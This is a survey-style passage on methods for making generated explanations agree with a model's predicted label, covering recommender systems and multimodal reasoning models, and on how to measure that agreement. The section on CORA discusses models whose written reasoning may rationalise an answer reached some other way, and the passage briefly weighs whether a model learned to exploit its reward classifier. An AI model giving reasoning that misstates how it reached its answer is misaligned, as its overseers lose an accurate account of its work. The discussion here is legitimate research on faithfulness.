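The model gives a probability to each of the words "1" to "5". CIER averages the lists of numbers that represent these words inside the model, weighted by probability, and passes the result to the generator. With the distribution suggested earlier for the bowls (0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05), "3" would get half the weight, "4" a quarter, and the other three words a quarter between them. The generator therefore also receives some information about how certain the prediction was.

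In training, the generator receives the gold rating rather than the predicted one. So it learns how people write when they give 3 stars, then writes that way when the model predicts a 3. It also learns from the many pairs in the data whose rating and text don't match. CIER sometimes replaces the single rating with a distribution, such as 0.8 on 3 stars and 0.1 each on 2 and 4, to prepare the generator for uncertain predictions.

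A useful control is CIER-M, the same system with the predicted rating masked while it writes. The table gives the percentage of explanations that agree with the predicted rating according to OpenAI's GPT-4, a BERT sentiment classifier (which allowed a difference of one star) and human annotators:

| Judge | System | Yelp | Amazon films | TripAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | rating masked | 87.0 | 81.8 | 88.0 |
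| GPT-4 | rating supplied | 90.2 | 89.8 | 91.6 |
| Sentiment classifier | rating masked | 69.8 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| Sentiment classifier | rating supplied | 70.6 | 77.6 | 82.2 |
| People | rating masked | 69.5 | 60.5 | 83.5 |
| People | rating supplied | 73.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 |

Supplying the rating helps in every comparison, but usually not by much. The annotators judged only 100 examples per dataset, and with so few, a six-point gap can easily be due to chance. Of their three results, only the gain for films is large enough to stand out. The gain was also largest for films when GPT-4 judged 500 explanations from each system.

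Even when the generator has the rating, its explanation often doesn't match it. On Yelp and the film data, people rejected about a quarter of the pairs. Liu, Ding and colleagues present as a success a predicted rating of 1 star with the explanation "the pool is a bit small and the gym is a bit small". This is a complaint, but many readers would take it for 2 or 3 stars.

In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) give the language model that writes the explanation the reasons for the prediction as well as its label. They argue that a review records a customer's opinion, so a system trained to imitate reviews won't report its own reasons. FIRE first uses a language model to extract users' needs and items' features from past reviews, and sorts them into groups such as "attentive concierge". A classifier built from decision trees then predicts whether the user's view of the item will be positive,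 neutral or negative. A method called SHAP calculates how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. Finally, a language model receives the most influential inputs, the predicted label and instructions to write 20 to 30 words linking a need to a feature.

Sani and colleagues show agreement only in scatter plots and don't report an agreement rate. They used a sentiment classifier to score each explanation from 0 (strongly negative) to 1 (strongly positive). FIRE's explanations score close to 0 for negative predictions and close to 1 for positive ones, but their scores vary widely for neutral predictions. The trend is much weaker for the competing systems, including CIER. FIRE's explanations have to match only three classes, which is easier than matching five star ratings, though FIRE predicts those three classes about as accurately as its competitors do.

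### Agreement by construction

FIRE's explanations agree with its labels because the prompt contains the label. If we replaced each predicted label with a random one and left the rest of the system alone, the language model would still write text whose sentiment matched the label, and the scatter plots would probably look much the same. High agreement in such a system is therefore evidence that the generator follows its input, but not evidence about how the classifier reached the label. Following the input isn't trivial, as CIER's remaining mismatches show.

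One defense of CIER is that the label causally shapes the text, whereas in a parallel design the two may match only because most reviews are positive. A different rating in CIER leads to a different text, and the comparison with the masked version measures that influence. Wiegreffe and colleagues argued that a rationale should depend on the predicted label in this way.

The reply is right about dependence, but here the label influences the text, whereas a rationale has to report what led to the label. In the earlier example, the classifier outputs 3 stars for the bowls because of the phrase "that's ok". A generator that receives the review and the 3 writes "bright, but they tip over". If it had received a 5, it would have written "lovely bright colors". The text follows the label but never mentions the phrase. A text written after the label can be faithful only by luck unless the generator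 also has information about what led to the label, which FIRE tries to provide.

Even then, requiring agreement can distort the explanation. FIRE picks the inputs with the largest SHAP values regardless of sign, so some of them may have counted against the predicted label. Sani and colleagues say the prompt includes the names of these inputs and the predicted label, but they don't mention the direction in which each input counted. If spacious bathrooms counted toward a positive label and the classifier still predicted "negative", the language model would have to fit the bathrooms into a negative text. It might write "The bathrooms may not meet your needs", which agrees with the label but reverses the bathrooms' effect on the prediction.

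#### Making the text depend on the label

*Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues, 2023) trains an explanation generator to depend on the label it receives with the input. During training, the generator also receives the input with the label masked. In the masked case, *masked label regularization* rewards maximum uncertainty about the words of the explanation. This uncertainty is measured by entropy, −Σ p · log p, which is 0.69 nats for two equally likely words and 0.33 nats for two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

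To test the regularizer's effect, the researchers gave the trained model every possible label for each input and counted the inputs for which all the explanations differed. Averaged over three reasoning datasets, the share of such inputs rose from 78.4% without the regularizer to 88.7% with it. The largest gain, from 54.8% to 74.7%, was on a task where the model decides which of two statements makes sense.

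Explanations can vary more with the predicted label without being much more informative about it. Veerubhotla and colleagues found this when they also measured how much an explanation helps a second model guess the label, compared with the input alone. On average, that help only rose from 7.62 points to 7.88, and on one dataset it fell from 6.01 to 4.54.

The goal is also a little odd, since parts of a good rationale are predictable without the label. Almost any explanation of the bowls' rating will mention the tipping. A generator whose output depended entirely on the label would describe the review poorly. The regularizer has a very small weight in the loss (0.0001), which presumably prevents such complete dependence.

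#### Recovering the classifier's own output

In *WeNLEX*, Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) set a harder condition, that the classifier should be able to recover its own prediction from the explanation. They explain a classifier that looks for several diseases in chest X-rays. For each disease it predicts, a text encoder produces a *sentence embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a sentence. Another network turns the embedding into an image, and the classifier labels that image. The classification loss increases as this label differs more from the classifier's label for the original X-ray. The target is the classifier's output, even when it is wrong, because the explanation should be faithful to the classifier and not to the doctors' annotations.

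WeNLEX has two more losses. One compares the classifier's internal features for the original and generated images. The other keeps the embeddings close to those of sentences written by clinicians. WeNLEX requires only five of these sentences per disease.

All of this happens before the embedding becomes words, so the embedding could again contain information that the words leave out. Here, however, Rio-Torto and colleagues checked the words. They had a separate medical model read each finished explanation and say whether the disease was present:

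| Losses in use | Label recovered from the text | Decision changed after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' sentences only | 86.89% | 91.95% |
| Plus image features | 77.84% | 92.48% |
| Plus classification | 90.46% | 91.48% |

The classification loss raised recovery by almost 13 points, but most of that gain made up for a drop that followed the addition of the feature loss. The last column shows how often the classifier changed its decision when the part of the X-ray that the explanation referred to was covered. That rate barely changed. The explanations conveyed the label better but were no better at pointing to the regions that the classifier depended on.

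### Rewards for the finished text

*Reinforcement learning* can train a model on the words it generates rather than on human references. The model generates several texts for the same input, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring texts more likely. No gradient has to pass through the words.

Pan and Wei (2026), in *Curr-RLCER*, apply this to recommendations with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They train it first to judge whether a user likes an item, then to choose a rating and finally to write an explanation. In the last stage, a fixed sentiment classifier C reads each explanation and assigns it a rating, and the model receives the reward

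1 − |C(text) − gold rating| / 4.

If the gold rating of the bowls is 3, an explanation gets a reward of 1 when C assigns it 3 stars, 0.75 when C assigns it 4, and 0.5 when C assigns it 5. Other rewards favor short answers and similarity to a reference explanation written by GPT-3.5.

The reward is based on the gold rating, although Pan and Wei present it as a way to align explanations with predicted ratings. The predicted rating comes from a separate prompt and isn't part of the formula. If the model predicts 5 for the bowls, an explanation that fits the 5 gets half the reward of one that contradicts it. The explanation and the predicted rating agree only to the extent that both are correct, and a wrong prediction gets an explanation of the correct rating.

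The prompt creates a second conflict. It asks the model to explain "why the user would enjoy this item", yet when the gold rating is 1 star, the full reward goes to text that reads as a 1-star verdict. Low ratings are rare in Amazon data, so this conflict has little effect on average scores, but a mismatch is most likely to confuse a user when the rating is low.

Pan and Wei had three judges rate the explanations: GPT-3.5, a sentiment classifier and five researchers. Each cell gives the best score among three earlier systems (CER was one of them), followed by the score of Curr-RLCER:

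| Judge | Baby products | Sports | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 → 0.83 | 0.72 → 0.85 | 0.75 → 0.87 |
| Sentiment classifier | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.90 | 0.82 → 0.92 |
| People | 0.76 → 0.86 | 0.74 → 0.89 | 0.73 → 0.90 |

Half of each score measures how close the text is to the predicted label, and the other half measures how close each of them is to the gold rating, so these scores aren't agreement rates. On the distribution of Sports ratings given earlier, a program that always predicted 5 stars and wrote very positive text would score about 0.92, which is higher than Curr-RLCER scores on Sports with any of the judges.

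The comparison is also uneven because Curr-RLCER receives the user's review as part of its input and can largely infer from it how satisfied the user was. CER has to predict the rating without the review. This difference probably explains much of the fall in the average rating error for baby products, from 0.80 stars to 0.33.

The ablation is better evidence for the reward itself. Without the reward, the sentiment classifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for baby products and from 0.92 to 0.85 for clothing. If the texts are about equally far from the gold and predicted ratings, the first drop means that the average distance between text and rating grew from roughly 0.3 stars to 0.8. However, the reward made the explanations slightly less similar to the references. The model's lead over the earlier systems is about as large with human judges, which suggests that it did not simply learn to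 exploit quirks of the classifier used for the reward.

#### Reasoning and answers

Many recent language models use a text-first design, writing out their reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning for such models often rewards only a correct answer in the required format. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a model predicts what a program will return, reasoning that tracks the variables incorrectly but reaches the right value gets the same reward as reasoning that is right at every step. The paper's own reward gives the flawed reasoning partial credit at most. However, it compares the reasoning with what the program actually does, so it rewards correct reasoning and not a faithful account of how the model found its answer.

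*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how answer-only rewards affect agreement between reasoning and answer in a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images and videos. A language model judged whether the two were consistent. After training with these rewards, consistency fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on a mathematics test and from 82.3% to 79.7% on a video test.

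An alternative, ACRE, shuffles the answer options and has the model answer again from the same reasoning. The extra reward is highest when both answers are the same and correct. Consistency rose to 87.5% and 82.8%, slightly above the level before reinforcement learning. On the video test, the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling rose from 49.8% to 74.6%. Part of the earlier fragility was superficial, because reasoning that ends with "the answer is (C)" points to the wrong option once the order changes.

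In Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, the target is the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. A small classifier, trained on about 90,000 examples derived from GPT-5's judgments, estimates the probability that the question and the reasoning together imply the answer. This probability becomes an additional reward alongside the one for correctness. The table shows how often reasoning and answer were inconsistent in some of the 20 combinations of model and test:

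| Model | Test | Answer-only reward | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | visual puzzles | 16.29% | 3.37% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | visual puzzles | 30.21% | 5.03% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MathVista | 10.05% | 15.08% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | MathVision | 46.96% | 54.78% |

Inconsistency fell in 17 of the 20 combinations, including all ten with the two larger models. To explain the three exceptions, Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write incomplete or empty reasoning, which leaves little for the reward to score.

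They also found that when the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was correct more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. In those cases the model evidently reached its answer some other way than through the reasoning it had just written. A model rewarded for agreement can start to base its answer on its reasoning, or it can learn to write reasoning that leads to the answer it would have given anyway. The consistency classifier receives only the question, the reasoning and the answer, so it can't distinguish the two. ACRE's second answer doesn't distinguish them either, because the model still has the image or video and can get the same answer from it again.

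The table sets the designs side by side:

| Design | What the training signal reads | Target | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, dual-view model | hidden states | each view's prediction, plus the gold label | parallel |
| Liu, Yin and Wang, explanation factor | finished explanation | probability of the gold label | parallel |
| Raczyński and colleagues, CER | hidden states at reference words | predicted label | parallel |
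| Liu, Ding and colleagues, CIER | no agreement signal | none; the generator receives the predicted label | label first |
| Sani and colleagues, FIRE | no agreement signal | none; the prompt contains the predicted label | label first |
| Veerubhotla and colleagues, masked labels | word probabilities with the label masked | uncertainty without the label | label first |
| Rio-Torto and colleagues, WeNLEX | sentence embedding | predicted label | label first |
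| Pan and Wei, Curr-RLCER | finished explanation | gold label | separate prompts |
| Huang, Huang and colleagues, ACRE | two answers from the same reasoning | gold label and agreement | text first |
| Cao and colleagues, CORA | finished reasoning and answer | the model's own answer | text first |

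## Measuring agreement between text and label

Measures of agreement compare at least two of three labels. Let g be the gold label, p the predicted label and e the explanation-based label, which a reader assigns after seeing the text alone. For N reviews, label agreement is

agreement = (1/N) · Σ [e = p],

where the bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. The reader can be a person, a sentiment classifier or a large language model. Researchers also differ on how close e has to be to p, and some compare e with g instead. These choices can change the result a great deal. For one recommender's explanations on Yelp, people found that 62% fitted the predicted rating, while GPT-4 put the figure at 87%.

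### Classifiers inside the model

Chan and colleagues' disagreement rate, which fell from 11.9% to 6.3% with their penalty, uses no outside reader:

disagreement = (1/N) · Σ [p_source ≠ p_summary].

The disagreement rate takes almost no compute and can cover every review. But the second label comes from the decoder's hidden states, so it isn't an explanation-based label. The rate also exists only for models with two classifiers, so it can't be used to compare the dual-view model with the 2018 model or with customers' own headlines and stars, which would be a natural standard. And because the inconsistency loss trains the two classifiers to agree, the rate would probably fall even if the headlines stayed the same.

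### A separate sentiment classifier

A classifier outside the model can read the finished words. Chu and Liu (2018), in *MeanSum*, used one to evaluate summaries of eight reviews of the same business. They had few human-written summaries to compare with, so they trained a classifier C to predict star ratings from single reviews and then applied it to the summaries:

sentiment accuracy = (1/N) · Σ [C(summary) = average gold rating of the eight reviews, rounded].

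This formula compares e with g to measure whether a summary conveys the sentiment of its input. It does not include the predicted label, so measuring label agreement would require replacing the average gold rating with p. The two versions give different results whenever a prediction is wrong.

On Yelp, MeanSum's summaries scored 51.75%, compared with 42.95% for a method that copies sentences from the reviews. Human raters saw much less difference. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the sentiment of 100 summaries fitted the reviews, and the averages were 3.91 for MeanSum and 3.87 for the copying method.

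One example shows how coarse the measure is. Six customers loved a nail salon, two were furious, and the average rating was 4. The copying method picked a complaint about a rude employee, which C rated 1. MeanSum generated a summary saying this was probably "the best mani/pedi I have ever had", which C rated 5. Both count as equally wrong, although the first misses by three stars and the second by only one. The target is also odd because it may be a rating that nobody gave, since six ratings of 5 and two of 1 would average exactly 4.

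A summary can have the right overall sentiment and still get the details wrong. For the bowls, "roomy and steady, but the colors are dull" might well receive the correct 3 stars. Two later measures compare finer details with the source. In *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, Malon (2023) tests whether each sentence of a summary follows from each review. The best automatic checker reached a balanced accuracy of 0.797, compared with 0.5 for guessing, on 1,920 pairs of sentences and Amazon reviews that crowdworkers had judged.

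*A Sentiment Consolidation Framework for Meta-Review Generation* (Li, Lau and Hovy, 2024) evaluates summaries of peer reviews of scientific papers by comparing their sentiment on each aspect, such as novelty or clarity, with the sentiment that GPT-4 predicts from the reviews. GPT-4 is an unreliable standard, since it was right 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the aspect, when it predicted the sentiment of human-written summaries from the reviews. Both measures compare the text with its source, so neither would detect that a good summary of the bowl review doesn't fit a predicted 5.

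### Counting near misses

Exact matching counts a 4-star text and a 1-star text as equally wrong when the predicted rating is 5. Liu and colleagues, who built the recommender CIER, instead count a text as coherent if |e − p| ≤ 1, where e is the rating a classifier gives the text and p is the predicted rating. They justify this margin by users' personal habits and the differences between datasets. A text rated 3 therefore agrees with a predicted 2, 3 or 4.

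Sani and colleagues call the rule overly lenient, especially when most ratings are positive. A simple case supports them. Imagine a recommender that writes "nice, but slightly small" about every product, and a classifier that always rates this 4. The text is within one star of every predicted 3, 4 and 5, which together make up 92.8% of the Sports distribution. On the three datasets that CIER used, the same shares follow from the class ratios that Sani and colleagues report:

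| Within one star | Yelp | Amazon films | TripAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIER | 70.6% | 77.6% | 82.2% |
| Same 4-star text for every item | 87% | 86% | 95% |

If the predicted ratings are distributed like the customers' ratings, as assumed in the second row, a system that ignored its own predictions would beat CIER on all three datasets.

Pan and Wei give partial credit in their evaluation of Curr-RLCER:

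coherence = 1 − |p − e| / 4.

This measure is their training reward, computed with the predicted rating instead of the gold one. It uses more information than a yes-or-no rule, but the scores look high even for unrelated pairs. Two ratings drawn at random from the Sports distribution differ by 0.95 stars on average, which gives a coherence of 0.76.

Pan and Wei point out that text and label can both be wrong and still match. They therefore add a term for accuracy:

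accuracy = 1 − (|g − p| + |g − e|) / 8,
score = (coherence + accuracy) / 2.

For the bowls, with a gold label of 3, the formulas give these values:

| Predicted label | Text reads as | Coherence | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The pair in the second row doesn't match, but it scores higher than the matching pair in the third. That ranking is reasonable for a shopper, since a rave review of tippy bowls is worse than a slight mismatch. But the score is a confusing test of whether the text fits the prediction, because it also penalizes the text for the classifier's mistake. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the two terms separately, which Pan and Wei's comparison of systems doesn't do.

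### Agreement by chance

If most labels are 4 or 5 and most texts are positive, many pairs will match even if the texts have nothing to do with the labels. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement A with the agreement A_c that would occur by chance:

κ = (A − A_c) / (1 − A_c).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To find A_c, suppose that text and label each follow the Sports distribution, independently of each other. The chance of an exact match is then the 43% mentioned earlier, which is the sum of the squared shares:

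0.033² + 0.039² + 0.091² + 0.229² + 0.608² = 0.43.

The one-star rule also accepts neighboring ratings. Each pair of neighbors can occur in two orders, which adds

2 · (0.033·0.039 + 0.039·0.091 + 0.091·0.229 + 0.229·0.608) = 0.33,

for a total of 0.76. Most of the increase comes from pairs of 4 and 5. The same observed figure of 90% then means quite different things:

| Measure | By chance | Observed | Corrected for chance |
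|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Within one star | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 1 − \|p − e\| / 4 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

*Krippendorff's alpha* makes a similar correction and works with more than two raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the label distribution. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three people sort political texts into two classes for each of 14 tasks. On the fiscal policy task, the raters agreed on 88% of texts and alpha was 0.73. On the task about commercial issues, which came up in few of the texts, they agreed on 90% but alpha was only 0.37. Nakamura, Tan and Yean warn that with 100 texts and such lopsided classes, a single changed label can change alpha greatly.

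A high overall rate can also hide failures at the rare ratings. Ratings of 4 and 5 make up 83.7% of the Sports data. If every text labelled 4 or 5 matched its label, but only 39% of those labelled 1, 2 or 3 did, exact agreement would still be 90%. Reporting agreement separately for each predicted rating would reveal these failures, though it requires a sample with enough low ratings.

Kappa's baseline assumes that text and label are independent, but both come from the same review. If a classifier and a summarizer each match the gold label on 73% of reviews and make unrelated mistakes, the arithmetic given earlier for two such classifiers implies that they would agree on 55% to 61% of reviews just because both respond to the customer's opinion. With that baseline, an observed agreement of 90% gives a corrected score of 0.75 to 0.78 instead of 0.82. This baseline is better for testing whether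 the text is connected to the label beyond what the review explains.

### Errors by the reading classifier

A classifier that reads the texts makes mistakes of its own. Let a be the true rate of agreement, meaning the rate that careful human readers would find. Let r be the probability that the classifier returns p for a text that really does read as p, and h the probability that it returns p for a text that reads as something else. The measured agreement is then

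m = a · r + (1 − a) · h.

The classifier that Chu and Liu used was right on 72% of Yelp reviews, which they describe as close to the best available in 2018. If its errors were spread evenly over the other four ratings, r would be 0.72 and h would be 0.07. The table starts with this classifier and then gives two others:

| True agreement | r | h | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.72 | 0.07 | 72% |
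| 90% | 0.72 | 0.07 | 66% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.025 | 81% |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 78% |

In the first three rows, the errors lower the measured agreement because most pairs match and a random misreading usually turns a match into a mismatch. With this classifier, even a perfect system couldn't score above 72%.

In the last row, by contrast, the reading classifier's mistakes tend to fall on the predicted label, so the measured rate is 8 points too high. This can easily happen when ratings are skewed. A reading classifier that defaults to 5 stars when a text expresses no opinion will count "ice cream maker" as a match for a predicted 5. It can also happen when the reading classifier was trained on the same reviews as the classifier it is checking. If both learned that "my complaint is" goes with 5 stars, a text about a complaint will match a predicted 5, although most people would rate it 1 or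 2. A reading classifier trained on other data is less likely to share such cues.

People can estimate r and h by labeling a few hundred texts, then correct the measured rate with a = (m − h) / (r − h). If the 72% accuracy carried over from reviews to summaries, MeanSum's 51.75% would correspond to about 69%, and the copying method's 42.95% to about 55%. The correction doesn't change which system scores higher as long as r and h are the same for both. But if one system writes vaguer texts, the classifier may misclassify them more often, and the ranking can be wrong.

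Accuracy against star ratings is only a rough guide to r, because customers' words and stars don't always match. *Fault of Our Stars* (2026) found that the sentiment of the text didn't fit the rating in 18.6% of reviews. Many of these came from people who give stars sparingly or who seem to give 5 stars out of obligation. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) compared a sentiment classifier with the stars on 17,012 app reviews. The classifier agreed well with the stars on positive and negative reviews, with F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.81, but scored only 0.14 on three-star reviews. Customers often write three-star reviews in clearly positive or negative language, so many of the apparent errors were probably correct readings of the text.

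CIER's results suggest that sentiment classifiers misread short explanations often enough to matter. Human annotators accepted 73.5% of its explanations on Yelp and 87.0% on TripAdvisor, while the sentiment classifier accepted only 70.6% and 82.2%, even though the annotators' rules were mostly stricter than the classifier's one-star rule.

### Human annotation

Raczyński and colleagues ran the most detailed human study of label agreement. Their annotators saw an explanation next to a predicted rating, rounded to a whole number, and applied the star-by-star rules described earlier, under which only 1 and 5 stars require a wholly one-sided text. For 2 and 4 stars, annotators accepted a point on the other side if words such as "slightly" or "little bit" marked it as minor. Under these rules, "they have a great drink selection" fits a 5, while "the parking lot is always full" doesn't. The two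 annotators' agreement in the trial was 92% at first and then 96%, high enough that only one of them judged each pair afterwards.

The main study covered 1,800 pairs. For each of three datasets, Raczyński and colleagues drew 200 examples and judged the output of PETER+ (the baseline), the output of CER (which adds a penalty for mismatches) and the reference explanation with the customer's own rating. Each annotator judged half of the pairs from every source, so a strict annotator couldn't put one system at a disadvantage. The table gives the percentage of coherent pairs from each source, with a calculated figure for comparison in the last column:

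| Dataset | PETER+ | CER | Reference data | Praise for every item (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 65.0 | 68.0 | 73.5 | 72 |
| Amazon films | 60.0 | 63.5 | 70.0 | 68 |
| TripAdvisor | 82.5 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 78 |

The last column is the share of 4- and 5-star ratings in each dataset, again from the ratios reported by Sani and colleagues. A wholly positive text counts as agreeing with either rating, so a system that praised everything would score roughly this share. On Yelp and the film data, PETER+ and CER score below it, and the reference explanations score barely above it. On TripAdvisor, constant praise would score higher than the reference explanations. Raczyński and colleagues note that both systems rarely predict low ratings there, which may be why both score so high.

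#### How many examples the comparison needs

CER scores higher than PETER+ on all three datasets, but the differences are small for samples of 200. On Yelp, the annotators accepted 136 pairs from CER and 130 from PETER+. If we treat the two samples as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the Yelp difference runs from about −6 to +12 points. For TripAdvisor, where the difference is largest, it runs from just below 0 to +13.

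Suppose the true differences are as large as the observed ones, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting them at the usual 5% level. They would then need about this many annotated pairs from each system:

| Dataset | Observed difference | Pairs needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 3.0 points | 3,900 |
| Amazon films | 3.5 points | 3,000 |
| TripAdvisor | 6.5 points | 450 |

Both systems explained the same 200 examples, so a paired test would need fewer examples. It uses only those on which one system's text passes and the other's fails. If these made up 20% of the Yelp examples, about 1,700 examples would be enough. Raczyński and colleagues don't report this share. The TripAdvisor difference might well be significant in a paired test with the existing data, but the other two differences are unlikely to be.

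Liu and colleagues later had other people annotate CER and PETER, the version of the baseline without item features, in the same way. CER again scored higher on Yelp (65.6% to 62.0%) and the film data (66.0% to 63.0%), but slightly lower on TripAdvisor (82.5% to 84.0%). With about 100 examples per dataset, these results neither confirm nor refute the earlier one.

Annotators who see the predicted rating may also interpret the text to fit it. In a related test, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) had two people judge sentiment and emotion labels for 40 pieces of text. When they could see a language model's labels, they agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. Hiding the labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer. With only 40 texts, the test could have missed a moderate effect. When p is hidden, annotators also produce a rating e that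 works with every formula above, including those that correct for chance.

#### A metric trained on the annotations

Raczyński and colleagues also used their annotations to train an automatic judge. They put each explanation into a sentence that depends on the predicted rating, such as "An example of slightly negative review is it 's a fun movie". A classifier based on BERT then decides whether the sentence is correct. They trained ten copies with the same design and applied them to all the systems' outputs:

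| | Yelp | Amazon films | TripAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETER+, lowest and highest run | 51%, 91% | 37%, 89% | 79%, 95% |
| PETER+, average | 82.2% | 67.8% | 90.6% |
| CER, average | 83.6% | 68.0% | 89.3% |
| Runs that put CER ahead | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The absolute coherence scores are of little use because they vary widely between runs. The same film explanations from PETER+ score 37% coherent in one run and 89% in another, while people judge 60% of them coherent. Comparisons between the two systems within a run are steadier, since a copy of the scoring model that overrates one system also overrates the other. On Yelp, all ten copies rank the two systems in the same order as people do.

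On TripAdvisor, however, all ten runs reverse it. The runs aren't independent evidence, because they learned from the same annotations and judged the same texts, so they can share a bias. Raczyński and colleagues suggest that CER still comes closer to the reference data, which the metric rates lower than either system. But the reference explanations are also less coherent there by the human count, so being close to them is no advantage. The researchers accept that the conflict makes it hard to draw clear conclusions about CER on this dataset.

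### Language models as judges

A large language model can judge texts without special training. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 guidelines on which sentiment fits each rating and had it answer "Yes" or "No" for 500 explanations from each system. Their human annotators were consistent with each other, with a kappa of 0.92 in a trial on 200 examples. These are the percentages of coherent pairs on Yelp:

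| System | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| PETER | 62.0 | 87.2 |
| CER | 65.6 | 88.8 |
| CIER with the rating masked | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| CIER | 73.5 | 90.2 |

GPT-4 was much more lenient than people, rejecting 9.8% of CIER's pairs where they rejected 26.5%. Even if GPT-4 accepted every pair that people accepted, it must also have accepted about 63% of those that people rejected, assuming the two samples were similar, so h in the earlier formula was at least 0.63. This leniency also narrowed the gap between the best and worst systems, from 11.5 points when people judged to 3.2 when GPT-4 did. The masked version of CIER ranked second with people and last with GPT-4.

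Part of the problem may be that a judge that sees both the rating and the text only has to find the pair acceptable. The alternative is to show the judge only the text and ask for a rating. *CARE* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind for Yelp reviews, which defines 3, for example, as mixed or neutral and 4 as mostly positive with only minor issues. Pan and Wei also had GPT-3.5 rate each explanation instead of approving or rejecting it.

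#### Short and mixed texts

Recent models classify the sentiment of short texts well when they only have to choose between positive and negative. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, tested models on single sentences from film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The models matched 92.25% to 95.25% of the labels, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.85 to 0.91, since guessing would match 50%. Most of the misses were mixed sentences. The labels came from the critic's overall verdict on the film, so a single sentence could express the opposite sentiment. The test had only two classes, but a judge of review summaries also has to tell 3 stars from 4, where mixed texts matter most.

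*Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026) concludes that language models handle mixed product feedback much better than methods that add up the sentiment of single words. On one set of responses, word-by-word scoring gave 58% positive and 22% negative, while a later count gave 76% and 6%. The improvement is over a weak method, and the comparison doesn't show how often the models are right about individual mixed texts.

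Nakamura and colleagues provide better evidence on ambiguous texts, though their tasks covered political topics and rhetoric rather than star ratings. They compared 13 language models with one of their three human coders at a time, and used the other two to sort the texts into clear and ambiguous. In the tasks where people were fairly consistent, the models agreed with the remaining coder on about 89% of the clear texts but only 66% of the ambiguous ones. With two classes, 66% isn't far above guessing. The models also disagreed with each other much more on the ambiguous texts.

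Researchers can have several models rate the same summaries and send the ones they disagree on to human readers. Clearer instructions also help. In one task, a more detailed rulebook raised alpha among the human coders from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the newer models also agreed more closely with the human coders, though two of the smaller models did worse with the longer rules. For star ratings, the rulebook would need to cover mixed opinions such as "bright, but they tip over" and texts such as "these are bowls" that express no opinion.

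Some texts will remain ambiguous under any rules. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range for these instead of forcing each one into a class, and their method also works for label agreement. Suppose that careful readers can't determine the rating of 120 out of 1,000 summaries, and that 790 of the other 880 match the predicted label. Agreement is then between 79%, if none of the ambiguous summaries count as matches, and 91%, if all of them do. That range is wider than any difference between CER and PETER+ in the human study.

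## Explanations that match the label without giving the reasons

How strongly a match with the predicted label suggests that a text gives the model's reasons depends on how often unfaithful texts also match. Suppose that half of a model's texts are faithful and that 95% of those match. If only 10% of the unfaithful texts matched, a match would raise the probability that a text is faithful from 50% to about 90%. If 85% of them matched, a match would raise it only to 53%, though a mismatch would still lower it to 25%.

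These figures are invented, but the higher match rate is more realistic for product reviews. On the three datasets that Raczyński and colleagues annotated, a system that praised every item would match 68% to 78% of the ratings without giving any reasons.

### Four ways to match

The next table has four invented reviews. In each case the classifier outputs 5 stars, and we stipulate which words led it there.

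| Review | What led to the 5 | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| "This pan heats evenly, and eggs slide right off." | "slide right off" | "great product" |
| "We love this tent! Up in five minutes, dry through two storms!" | "love" and the exclamation marks | "quick to set up and waterproof" |
| "These headphones are comfortable, and the battery lasts a week." | "comfortable" | "fantastic sound" |
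| "Great, another kettle that leaks. Just what I needed." | "great" and "just what I needed" | "great kettle, just what I needed" |

Someone who read only the generated texts would probably give all four products 5 stars, so label agreement is 100%.

The text for the pan restates the label, so it would suit any product with a predicted 5, whatever the classifier based that prediction on. This is called *label leakage*, where the text reveals the label without giving reasons for it. A program could reach perfect agreement without using the review by inserting the predicted label into "This is a …-star product".

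In the tent example, the generated text and the label agree because the customer's delight led them to write both the exclamation marks and the praise for the tent's features. The classifier used the exclamation marks, and the decoder used the praise. Comparing the text with the review won't reveal this problem, because the text is true to the review and quite convincing. Parallel designs are especially prone to it, because the review's overall tone is enough to make the two outputs match.

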